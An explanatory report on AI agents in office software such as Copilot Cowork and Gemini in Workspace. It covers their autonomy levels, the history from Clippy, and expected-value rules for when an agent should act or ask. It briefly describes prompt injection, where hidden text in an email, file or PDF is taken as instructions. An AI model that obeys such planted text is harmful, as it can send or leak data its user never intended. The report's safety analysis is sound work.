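# AI agents in office software: whether they are safe for non-technical staff, and how vendors set their autonomy

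## What an office agent does, and who supervises it

An AI agent is an AI model that plans steps and carries them out with software tools, checking results as it goes. In an office, the tools are the programs employees already use: the mailbox, the calendar, shared files, and sometimes the accounting or sales system. An employee describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent does the work in those programs. Microsoft sells such an agent as Copilot Cowork. Google has built similar functions into Gemini, the assistant in its Workspace suite of email, documents and calendars. Both companies started with assistants that only wrote text, which the industry came to call copilots.

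Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork names "information workers" as the intended users. Most of them know their own job well but have no training in programming, IT administration or security. Whether they can safely supervise an agent depends partly on them and partly on how much the vendor lets the agent do without asking them.

### How an agent works

A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent works in a loop. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result, revises the plan and repeats the process until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic, whose Claude models Microsoft uses in Cowork, gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding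 the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive and continues once the employee agrees.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The model does the planning. The harness gives it instructions and limits, such as a rule never to submit an expense without confirmation. Tools let it act on other programs, and the environment determines which files and systems it can reach. The model only produces text, some of which requests that a tool be run with particular settings, such as a recipient, a subject line and a message. The harness runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model produces the next step from everything it has received so far. If the tool belongs to another application, the agent reaches it through a connector, which lets the agent read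 from or write to that application.

Because of this design, the model receives the employee's request and the contents of a stranger's email in the same form. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model wrongly treats text in an email, file or web page as instructions.

### Answering, drafting and acting

The same model can do three different jobs in an accounts department. It can list the customers who owe money. It can draft a reminder email for staff to use or ignore, as a feature in Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Finance accounting software does after summarising a customer's overdue invoices, payment history and remaining credit. As an agent, it can also send the email. Microsoft advertises its Cowork agent as returning "a completed result, not just a draft or recommendation".

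*Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, distinguishes chatbots from agents by how they fail. It calls a chatbot's failure informational because the user spots the wrong answer and discards it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. It calls an agent's failure operational because the effects outlast the conversation, and an early wrong step can limit the corrections available later. The contrast is a little too clean, since people do send a chatbot's bad drafts without reading them, though a person still has to send them.

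### Chasing overdue invoices

An accounts clerk might type, "Find all invoices more than 30 days overdue, email each customer a reminder, and note it in the ledger." The table shows how Cowork might handle this if there were forty such invoices and the firm had connected its accounting system. It is based on Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* and the user guide.

| Step | What the agent does | What the clerk sees |
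|---|---|---|
| Request | Receives the instruction | Their own message in the chat |
| Plan | Breaks the job into steps and loads the functions it needs | A notice such as "Preparing to compose emails" |
| Read | Searches the ledger through a connector for unpaid invoices | A line of progress, without the detail of the search |
| Match | Looks up contacts and earlier correspondence | Another line of progress |
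| Draft | Writes forty reminders | Text appearing in the conversation |
| Send | Pauses for consent, then sends | An approval prompt with a preview of the email and buttons to send or cancel |
| Update | Writes a note against each invoice | An approval prompt, possibly with only a summary of the change |
| Report | Lists what it has done | A closing message and a step-by-step log in a side panel |

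An approval prompt is a dialog that shows a proposed action and waits for the user to allow or cancel it. According to Microsoft's user guide, users can skip the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation through a menu beside the prompt's button, or approve several waiting requests at once with "Approve All". Some background operations, such as running scripts, display no individual steps, according to the guide.

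### What acting changes

Forty customers will receive those emails, and none of them chose to deal with an agent. A wrong answer on the clerk's screen wastes a few minutes of the clerk's time, but a wrong reminder can annoy a customer who paid on time, and a reminder with the wrong attachment discloses one customer's account to another.

The clerk can undo some of these actions, but others are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes: no effect (R0), restorable (R1), compensable (R2), hard to recover (R3) and irreversible (R4). An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user has the authority to restore it alone, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. In the invoice job, searching the ledger is R0. Adding a note to the ledger is R1 if the system keeps the old version. Emailing a customer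 is R4, even if the clerk can delete the stored copy, because the customer may have read it.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that change course mid-task, treats email more leniently. It lists a sent email among the actions that a further action can make good, in this case a correction. The two classifications disagree less than they seem to, because the damage depends on what the email contained. A reminder to a customer who has already paid does little damage once an apology follows, but if the email disclosed another customer's bank details, an apology can't recover them. The tool's name and the button's label don't show what the email contains.

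Undoing an agent's edit can also do damage. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a small text file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and a program then restored a saved copy of the file. The restoration erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A clerk who rolls a shared spreadsheet back to yesterday's copy could similarly lose the payments entered this morning.

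Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives one of the few estimates of how often agents take actions that can't be undone. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, the company judged that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That is reassuring about agents in general but much less so for the clerk, because the main purpose of the invoice job is to email customers. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files dozens of times before sending anything outside the company.

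### The person in charge

Non-technical staff are employees who know their own job but lack training in programming, IT administration or security. The clerk, who is one of them, may know that one customer always pays on the last Friday of the month, that the finance director promised another customer sixty days to pay over the phone, and that a third customer has stopped replying because of a bereavement. An agent can't retrieve these facts through a connector if nobody wrote them down.

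Such knowledge seems to matter a lot when directing an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users who showed only a novice's grasp of the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, against 28 to 33% for those at intermediate level or above. Occupation made much less difference, with rates of 30% for people in software jobs and 26% for everyone else. Anthropic's examples of experts include an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can specify which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at month-end.

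This is good evidence that the clerk can get useful work out of an agent, but weaker evidence about safety. A model rated the transcripts on whether people achieved what they set out to do, not on what else the agent might have accessed or changed along the way. The clerk's knowledge is less help in spotting those side effects. The clerk usually cannot judge whether the agent has more access than the job requires. It often does under delegated permissions, the common arrangement in which an agent can reach whatever its user's own account can reach. The clerk also can't be expected to read a script, interpret a log, or find white text on a white background in a customer's PDF. Cowork has a "Show parameters" button that reveals the technical details of an action, but it helps only people who can understand them.

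Technical training does not remove the difficulty. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee found individual permission messages easy to understand but lost track of the agent's activity after bypassing them, and 57.9% of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. Better displays may solve only part of the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a very small test, with twelve participants, who found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned record of its steps but were also more confident that the agent had been right when they missed an error.

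The administrator, who sets what an organisation's software and users may do, shares the job of supervising the agent. But the clerk is at the screen when the emails go out. In the version of Cowork for personal accounts, Microsoft warns that Copilot may make mistakes or "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions", and tells users they are responsible for its actions.

### A scale of autonomy

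An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or confirming each step. Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys several newer scales, some of which grade a system by the range of tasks it can perform unaided.

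*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role. This scale is the most useful for questions about supervision because it grades what is left for the user to do.

| Level and user's role | The invoice job at this level | Office products near this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The clerk runs the job and asks for help with pieces of it | Copilots that summarise and draft |
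| 2. Collaborator | Clerk and agent share the work; the clerk edits reminders and takes over at will | Gemini in Workspace, when it prepares an email for the user to edit |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks which customers to leave alone | Cowork, when it asks questions or the clerk redirects it |
| 4. Approver | The agent does the job and stops only for consent or when stuck | Cowork, in an ordinary session |
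| 5. Observer | The agent chases invoices every night; the clerk can read the log or switch it off | Scheduled and event-driven tasks that need no further approval |

Published work supports some of these placements. Feng and colleagues put the "copilot" idea at level 1, with Microsoft Copilot as their example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded thirty products from public documents. It placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and found that agents built on business platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, often run at levels 3 to 5 once a company has deployed them. The index closed at the end of 2025, so the placements of Cowork and the newer Gemini functions are based on the vendors' own descriptions.

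Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) describes a preview card that users can review, edit and confirm before Gemini sends an email or schedules a meeting. Cowork is harder to place because Microsoft's descriptions of it differ. In Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), the user approves "each action", but the application card requires approval only for "sensitive" actions. The application card's rule fits the approver's role better. Cowork can also start work when a message arrives, and Microsoft invites users to "delegate the watching, not just the work". Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks* explains that Copilot Tasks, a related product, may collect approvals for recurring jobs in advance so that they can run unattended later. Users of these products can still pause or edit a schedule, so they keep more control than a pure observer.

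A single product can therefore operate at several levels, sometimes within one conversation. If the clerk approves the first reminder and ticks "Don't ask again", the agent sends the other thirty-nine at close to level 5. Staufer and colleagues similarly write that users of ChatGPT Agent may not anticipate which request will trigger a consequential action.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy level is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A designer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run all night. They don't assume that a lower level is always better. Users at level 4 may start approving actions carelessly, and users who intervene in material too complex for them to follow may make the result worse.

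### What counts as safe

An agent is safe for a particular person and task to the extent that harm is unlikely and small, that the person would notice it, and that someone could then reverse it. These factors combine roughly as follows:

lasting harm = likelihood × size × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of reversing)

If an agent enters a wrong note in the ledger, and the clerk has an 80% chance of noticing it in time and a 95% chance of then correcting it, about a quarter of the expected harm remains. If the agent has sent one customer's account to another, the chance of reversal is close to zero, so noticing at once hardly helps. These figures are invented, but they show why an approval prompt before an email prevents more harm than a log entry after it, provided that the clerk reads the prompt, because an error caught before sending does no harm.

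Anyone who delegates a task also hands over discretion about how to do it, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They asked 73 experienced users to rate failures in which an agent had departed from what its user expected. Participants considered the more severe failures harder to notice, and those who had never met a particular failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had. New users, such as an accounts clerk in the first week with an agent, may therefore be more likely to miss these failures. However, the study collected opinions about written scenarios and did not measure what people catch, and 45% of the participants worked in software engineering.

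## How office assistants moved from advice to action

In January 1997, twenty-nine years before Copilot Cowork, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character that answered questions about Word or Excel and interrupted with tips. By default it was a paperclip, which users nicknamed Clippy. Users still made every change themselves. Vendors have since let their assistants draft and edit documents and send email, and their reasons for doing so have changed.

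### Clippy and the research behind it

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, explains the motive for Clippy in his memoir, *Hardcore Software*. Each release added commands, and customers wrote in to request features that Office already had. When people needed help, they asked the one colleague who had mastered the software, whom Sinofsky calls the guru. The Office team set out to build similar help into the software.

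Part of the technology came from Lumière, a project that Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a study in which researchers gave people spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would offer suggestions. The "system" was a human expert in another room who watched the user's screen and typed advice. The experts could often work out what a user wanted, but they were typically unsure, and wrong guesses misled users, who took the advice seriously and started trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With practice, they became more cautious and broke their advice into smaller steps.

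The researchers' prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems. It tracked signs of difficulty, such as searching through several menus, undoing an action or pausing after a burst of work. From these it calculated how likely each problem was and how likely the user was to want help. It opened a small window only when the chance that the user wanted help passed a threshold. Users could move the threshold with a slider, which Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, calls a "volume control" for interruptions. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed. The team also tried weighing the benefit of each offer against the disruption it would cause, an idea Horvitz later developed into a general decision rule.

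Microsoft shipped only some of this. The Office Assistant covered thousands of possible goals in each program, according to Horvitz and colleagues, but it considered only the user's most recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. The component that reasoned with probabilities responded only when the user asked for help. The Office team wrote a separate, fairly simple set of rules to make the character pop up with tips. Horvitz writes that when the researchers heard about this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people.

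Clippy's best-known tip was an offer to help write a letter, which appeared when someone opened a new document and typed "Dear" and a name. Accepting it opened a complicated series of dialogs with options that few people used. Sinofsky calls this "the mistake". Luke Swartz, a Stanford student who interviewed Word users for a thesis on why people hated Clippy, also considered the letter offer Clippy's main fault. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz concluded that an assistant should leave users feeling in control and follow human etiquette, though some users found Clippy helpful.

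Sinofsky doubts that more of the research would have rescued the product. He argues that Office had too many commands for the technology of the time to guess well, and he still resents a Microsoft researcher who told *The Economist* that the product had used too little of the research. Microsoft never released the fuller design, so the argument can't be settled. The company switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 and later removed it. Sinofsky also recalls that technically skilled people who saw early versions either wanted to turn Clippy off immediately or thought it might suit somebody less technical.

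### Drafts for the user to edit

In March 2023, Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, returning to the problem that Clippy had failed to solve. Microsoft (2023) wrote that the average person uses only a handful of the thousands of commands in Office, and could now reach the rest by describing the result they wanted. Its main argument was that Copilot would save time. It claimed, without citing a source, that 80% of working time is lost to "busywork", and said Copilot would summarise email threads, suggest replies and write first drafts.

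Microsoft presented user control as a selling point. Users would decide what to "keep, modify or discard", and the drafts would sometimes be "usefully wrong". Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Powered Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Off Impressive Capabilities* (2023) quotes Microsoft scientist Jaime Teevan telling the launch audience, "We're going to make mistakes". Microsoft could admit this with little risk because, at that stage, a person still had to send every draft.

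Microsoft later gave another reason for the early limits. In 2023 it had written that Copilot "knows how to command apps", and gave animating a slide as an example. But Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) explained that the first models had not been powerful enough to command the applications, which left Copilot "a passive partner". The promise that users would stay in control therefore partly reflected what the software could do, and Microsoft relaxed the limits once the models improved.

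### Agents that a business sets up in advance

The next step was aimed at companies rather than individual employees. In May 2024, Microsoft began a private preview of autonomous agents in Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own assistants. In October, it announced that the public preview would follow in November (SiliconANGLE, 2024). An event, such as an incoming email, can start one of these agents without a request from an employee.

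ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview* describes a demonstration based on the consultancy McKinsey. When a client emails the firm, the agent picks out the client's name, company, proposal and timetable. It compares these with similar past work and emails the details to the most relevant expert. If it gets stuck, it refers the matter to a person. Otherwise, people make their decisions earlier, when they write the agent's instructions, which might include a rule never to email a particular address.

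Microsoft announced ten ready-made agents for its Dynamics 365 business software on the same day, and they differed in how much they left to staff. The Sales Qualification Agent drafted an email that a salesperson could send with one click, while the Supplier Communications Agent could update purchase orders automatically.

The case for office assistants had now shifted from helping one person write faster to giving a whole team more capacity. Microsoft's *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before* reported that McKinsey's pilot had shown a possible 90% cut in the time it takes to bring in a new client. Honeywell equated its productivity gains from Copilot to 187 extra full-time employees, based on an internal survey that 611 of 5,000 employees answered. In one Microsoft sales team, frequent Copilot users earned 9.4% more revenue per seller than infrequent users, but the best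 sellers may be keener on new tools.

Microsoft's better evidence came from an internal experiment with 600 participants, in which one support team resolved customer cases nearly 12% faster. The participants were using Copilot's question-and-answer function, so the result is a good argument for assistants that give advice, but it does not measure how much more time an agent would save by acting alone.

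### Agents that edit in Word and Excel

In September 2025 Microsoft brought agents into documents with Agent Mode, which could choose formulas, add sheets to a workbook, check the result and fix any errors it found. Microsoft's *Vibe working* (2025) gave a reason similar to the one behind Clippy: the full power of Excel was "available only to expert users". Microsoft first offered Agent Mode through Frontier, its early-access programme. It had planned to distribute the Excel version as a separate add-in, but instead included it in Copilot in Excel, with access for Frontier customers from 21 October, according to an amended notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2025).

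In Microsoft's own evaluation, Agent Mode scored 57.2% on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. That is below human-level accuracy, according to Petri's *Microsoft Introduces "Vibe Working" with Agent Mode in Word and Excel*. This is a concern given the tool's stated purpose, since people who can't build a financial model themselves will probably struggle to find mistakes in one an agent built.

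In April 2026 Microsoft made these functions generally available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and the default for Microsoft 365 Copilot customers. It explained that models had become better at following instructions and making multi-step edits, and said that Copilot "creates the most value when it performs the work". Over the previous month, attempts per user per week had risen by 52% in Word, 67% in Excel and 11% in PowerPoint, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings had risen by 21%, 65% and 25% respectively.

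These figures suggest that people prefer an assistant that makes changes over one that explains how to make them. They are weaker evidence of quality, because a user can give a thumbs-up before anyone notices a wrong formula. Microsoft did not publish a new accuracy score with the figures.

### From Claude Cowork to Copilot Cowork

Anthropic made an agent for programmers, Claude Code, before it made one for office work. According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic launches Cowork agent for non-technical users on Claude Max*, the company noticed that a growing share of Claude Code users gave the agent tasks unrelated to code. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which can read, change and create files on the user's own computer. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was at first a "research preview" for subscribers paying $100 or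 $200 a month. Four days after the release, Anthropic opened it to those paying $20, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026).

Anthropic warned new Cowork users that the agent could delete files and was vulnerable to prompt injection. It recommended clear instructions, which reduce accidents but can't prevent prompt injection. "It might be the first time you're using a more advanced tool," the company said, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Ars Technica, in *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing*, pointed out that a programmer using Claude Code could be expected to understand such risks, while less technical users might not foresee them.

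On 9 March, eight weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork. It had built the product with Anthropic and openly credited it with the idea. Microsoft's Jared Spataro told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had shown the value of such agents, whereas "Microsoft is all about commercialization". He considered Claude Cowork limited for corporate use because it ran on the user's device, without access to company data in the cloud. Copilot Cowork runs in the cloud, where it can draw on a company's email, meetings and files. In *Copilot Cowork*, Microsoft called turning a request into real actions the next step after finding an answer or drafting an email.

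Microsoft at first gave only a limited set of customers access to Copilot Cowork, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft announces Copilot Cowork with help from Anthropic*. On 30 March it extended the preview to Frontier customers. Its notice to administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), listed actions that would need the user's explicit approval, including sending messages, rescheduling meetings, and editing or moving files. The preview soon reached beyond specialists, and on 7 May Duke University's IT office announced in *Cowork now available in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) that Cowork was available in the university's version of Copilot. Microsoft made Cowork generally available on 16 June, as Moore reported in *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (2026).

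By November, Microsoft was also trying to help people decide what to delegate. *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) calls this often the hardest part of delegating. Early-access users now see suggested tasks drawn from their email, meetings and chats, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call. The suggestions appear below the box where users type, and Cowork starts only when somebody picks one, so they interrupt less than Clippy did. But accepting a suggestion sets an agent to work, rather than opening a series of dialogs as Clippy's offers did. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) reports that Microsoft also began rolling out Autopilot, an agent for background work, to Frontier customers at the conference.

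### What the adoption figures measure

Microsoft reported in November 2026, five months after Cowork became generally available, that "nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 are using Cowork". That is about 400 of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Agents of this kind have therefore passed the purchasing and security checks of many large organisations, or at least of some department within them.

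Microsoft did not define "using", however, so one active account in each of 400 companies might be enough to support the claim. The figure doesn't show how many employees use Cowork, how often, or whether they ask it to send emails or only to prepare slides. The company added that engagement was approaching that of Teams and Outlook, but again gave no numbers. Neither statement indicates how often Cowork makes mistakes. The figure also leaves out small firms, where an accounts clerk may have no IT department to call.

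Microsoft had used the same measure in October 2024, when it said 60% of the Fortune 500 used Microsoft 365 Copilot. At the time, the product mostly wrote and summarised text. Figures for paid accounts are more informative. In March 2026 Microsoft said that paid accounts had grown by more than 160% in a year and that daily use had risen tenfold, as quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Gets New Agentic Experiences, Copilot Cowork Preview, and More*. However, those figures cover Copilot as a whole and predate Cowork's release.

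### Google's later step

Google separated drafting from sending more explicitly. Employees can use its Workspace Studio to build automated routines, called flows, without writing code. At first, a flow could draft an email but not send it. On 17 August 2026, Google announced that flows could now take actions such as sending email (*New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases*, 2026).

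Google gave new controls for administrators as its reason, whereas Microsoft had cited better models. Google released the controls together with the new actions and argued that the controls would give administrators the confidence to allow more. Administrators began receiving the controls on 17 August. Employees began receiving the new actions on 20 August at organisations on Google's faster release schedule, and from 1 September at those on the slower one.

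### How the limits widened

Most of these products began with a restriction that the vendor later relaxed, sometimes within days.

| Product | First release | Later release | What widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents in Copilot Studio | Private preview, May 2024 | Public preview, November 2024 | Who could use it |
| Agent Mode in Word and Excel | Early access, September 2025 | Generally available, April 2026 | Who could use it, and the default |
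| Claude Cowork | Subscribers paying at least $100 a month, 12 January 2026 | Subscribers paying $20 a month, 16 January 2026 | Who could use it |
| Copilot Cowork | A few customers, 9 March 2026 | Generally available, 16 June 2026 | Who could use it |
| Workspace Studio | Flows could draft emails | Flows could send them, August 2026 | What it could do |

Google's change is the only one in the table that gave an existing product a new power. Microsoft has mostly added powers through new products and functions, and the change is easy to miss because they all carry the Copilot name. By spring 2026, a company that had bought Copilot in 2023 to write first drafts had an assistant that edited its spreadsheets by default.

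Microsoft turned on a set of Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents by default for customers that had Copilot and allowed the use of Anthropic's models. It also turned on Copilot Cowork by default for eligible organisations in Frontier, its early-access programme, and told their administrators that they did not need to do anything, although users had to install Cowork themselves. In the European Union, Cowork was off by default because of rules on where data may go. Clippy was originally on by default, but Microsoft later turned it off by default and then removed it from the product.

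### Demand, competition and oversight

Real demand supports the vendors' case. People were already using Claude Code for ordinary office tasks before Anthropic made a version for such work, and use of Copilot rose when it began to edit documents directly. But people who want an agent can still struggle to direct it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reviewed how vendors marketed 102 commercial agents, then asked 31 people to try typical tasks with two of them, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but ran into serious difficulties, partly because the agents' abilities did not match what they expected.

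Competition helps explain the pace. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork tool is coming to Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft was keen to benefit from the popularity of Anthropic's product, and Spataro's remarks suggest the same. A vendor that holds back may lose customers to its rivals. Holding back might also hurt customers, because employees who want an agent may install one that their employer can't see. But competition does not make agents safer, and it gives every vendor a reason to release its product before finishing the controls.

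Some critics object to the shift from advice to action. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They base this on earlier research and product marketing, not on measured harm in offices, and their strongest warning is about agents with no human limits. Cowork, which asks before it sends an email, is some way from that. Their argument still applies to each increase in autonomy, but it leaves open whether the time saved is worth the added risk.

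A narrower complaint is that vendors sold autonomy before the tools to oversee it were ready. Microsoft's release dates partly support this. Agent 365, Microsoft's service for monitoring agents across an organisation, was due for general release on 1 May 2026, about a month after Cowork reached Frontier customers. But a preview of Agent 365 had been available since the previous November, and the full version was due before Cowork's general release in June. The complaint therefore fits Cowork's preview better than its general release. The price of Agent 365, which Petri lists at $15 per user per month, may matter more to a small firm than the dates. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork: From conversation to action* advertises Agent 365 as a way to "take control of agent sprawl", a problem that grows as Microsoft sells more agents.

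The evidence is stronger for the tools that employees would use. When Microsoft made editing by agents the default in April 2026, it called control "non-negotiable". In the same announcement, it said its next work would include easier previews of changes and clearer explanations of what had changed and why.

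## When an assistant should act, ask or do nothing

Vendors have given assistants more autonomy as models and controls improved, but those improvements don't show which actions an assistant should still ask about. Eric Horvitz, who had worked on the Lumière research behind Clippy, proposed a way to calculate this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). It compares the average gain or loss from acting, asking and doing nothing, given how likely the user is to want the action.

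### Principles from a scheduling assistant

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build software that acts for people or to make software easier for people to operate themselves. Horvitz set out twelve principles for combining the two approaches and illustrated them with LookOut, an experimental add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, offered help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

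Several of the principles cover what an assistant should do when it is unsure of the user's goal. It should factor in that uncertainty, act only when acting has a higher expected value than not acting, and ask about important doubts while allowing for the annoyance a question may cause. Wrong guesses should do little harm, and users should be able to start or stop the service easily. When an assistant is unsure, Horvitz prefers "doing less" but doing it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not tell which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week.

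Horvitz's team found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it on those messages. The remaining principles include being courteous, remembering recent exchanges and continuing to learn from the user.

LookOut's boldest action was mild by today's standards, since a wrong guess only put an unwanted appointment form on one person's screen. By the same reasoning, an agent that emails customers should meet a much stricter standard before acting.

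### Comparing the three choices

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz gives a value, u, to each combination of what the assistant does and what the user wants. The expected values are then:

acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The lines cross at a threshold, and the assistant should act only if p is above it. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

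threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here, harm is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, and benefit is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises as the harm increases.

The assistant can also ask first. Asking about an unwanted action usually does less harm than taking it, but asking about a wanted action is less useful than taking it. Asking is therefore often the best choice when p is in the middle range, with the assistant doing nothing below a lower threshold and acting above a higher one. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant needs to be surer before it acts.

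### Invoice reminders, in minutes

Suppose an agent has drafted a payment reminder, and p is the probability that the clerk would want to send it if they knew all the facts. A correct reminder saves the clerk 5 minutes. A wrong one costs 120 minutes to repair, through phone calls, apologies and a corrected statement. Reading an approval prompt takes half a minute. These figures are invented, and they assume that the clerk approves every correct reminder. Doing nothing counts as zero, so:

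acting = 5p − 120(1 − p) = 125p − 120

If the agent could not ask, it should send the reminder only when p is above 120 ÷ 125, or 0.96.

Now suppose the agent can ask, and the clerk catches every wrong reminder. The repair cost disappears:

asking = 5p − 0.5

Asking beats doing nothing when 5p > 0.5, which means p > 0.1. Acting beats asking when:

125p − 120 > 5p − 0.5

120p > 119.5

p > 0.996, approximately

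The agent should ask in nearly every case. Answering a prompt takes half a minute and can prevent a loss of 120 minutes, so asking saves time overall if it prevents more than one such loss in every 240 prompts.

If the clerk catches only 30% of wrong reminders, the other 70% still go out. Each wrong proposal then costs an average of 0.7 × 120 = 84 minutes in repairs:

asking = 5p − 84(1 − p) − 0.5 = 89p − 84.5

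Asking now beats doing nothing only when p > 84.5 ÷ 89, or about 0.95. Acting beats asking when:

125p − 120 > 89p − 84.5

36p > 35.5

p > 0.986, approximately

The table shows the minutes gained or lost per reminder.

| Chance that the reminder is right | Send without asking | Ask a clerk who catches every error | Ask a clerk who catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −7.50 | 4.00 | −4.40 |
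| 0.97 | 1.25 | 4.35 | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | 3.75 | 4.45 | 3.61 |
| 0.999 | 4.88 | 4.50 | 4.41 |

If the agent is right 90% of the time, the attentive clerk saves 160 minutes on forty reminders, while the inattentive clerk loses 176 minutes and would be better off not doing the job.

The inattentive clerk's approval adds little information. Out of 100 reminders, the clerk approves the 90 correct ones and 7 of the 10 wrong ones, so an approved reminder is right about 93% of the time. That is still below the 96% needed to justify sending it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for agents that check their stored information. If the stakes are high enough, an unreliable check is useless because even a favourable result would not justify acting. If the stakes are low enough, the agent should act without checking.

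A prompt therefore helps only when its reader catches errors. On the figures above, it is pointless at every value of p if the clerk catches fewer than about 10% of them. This mattered less for LookOut because its users generally knew whether they wanted an appointment, whereas a clerk may approve a reminder without knowing that the customer has already paid.

### Actions that are easy to undo

Filing an email in a folder is a very different case. Suppose it saves 1 minute if correct and costs 1 minute to undo if wrong, and asking again takes half a minute. Even if the user catches every mistake:

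acting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

asking = p − 0.5

Asking is always worth half as much as acting. When p is above 0.5, both save time, but acting saves more. Below 0.5, both lose time, so the agent should leave the email where it is. Asking is therefore never the best choice, and a less careful user would make asking worse.

An agent that is 80% sure should therefore file the email without asking, but should not send the reminder without asking. Stakes and reversibility should set the threshold, because a single confidence cut-off for all actions would get one of these cases wrong. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: a fixed threshold based only on the probability of need may not be best unless the rule also accounts for the action's other features.

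Undoing the filing takes one minute only if the user notices the mistake soon. Designers can make some mistakes easier to correct. For example, an agent could hold its emails in the outbox for an hour, so that someone who checked there in time could fix some errors before the emails were sent.

### Vendors use coarser tiers

Vendors' published rules are much simpler than Horvitz's. Microsoft's Cowork requires approval for "sensitive" actions, which include scheduling a meeting as well as sending an email. Cowork labels its prompts for medium- and high-risk actions, but Microsoft's user guide doesn't explain how Cowork chooses the label. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, people must by default approve any action that can change data, but whoever builds the agent can alter this.

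Tiers based on the type of action apply much the same rule to sending a colleague a lunch invitation as to sending a customer an account statement. Users then have to review prompts that can prevent very little harm. But fixed tiers are predictable, and they don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy.

Current models also seem better at following rules than at judging unclear cases. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and similar tasks. When the instructions left room for doubt, the models often disagreed with three computer science students about whether to act. The paper also tested three models on cases that a written policy settled, and they chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A firm could therefore get more reliable behaviour from a rule such as "always ask before emailing a customer"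 than from an instruction to use good judgment.

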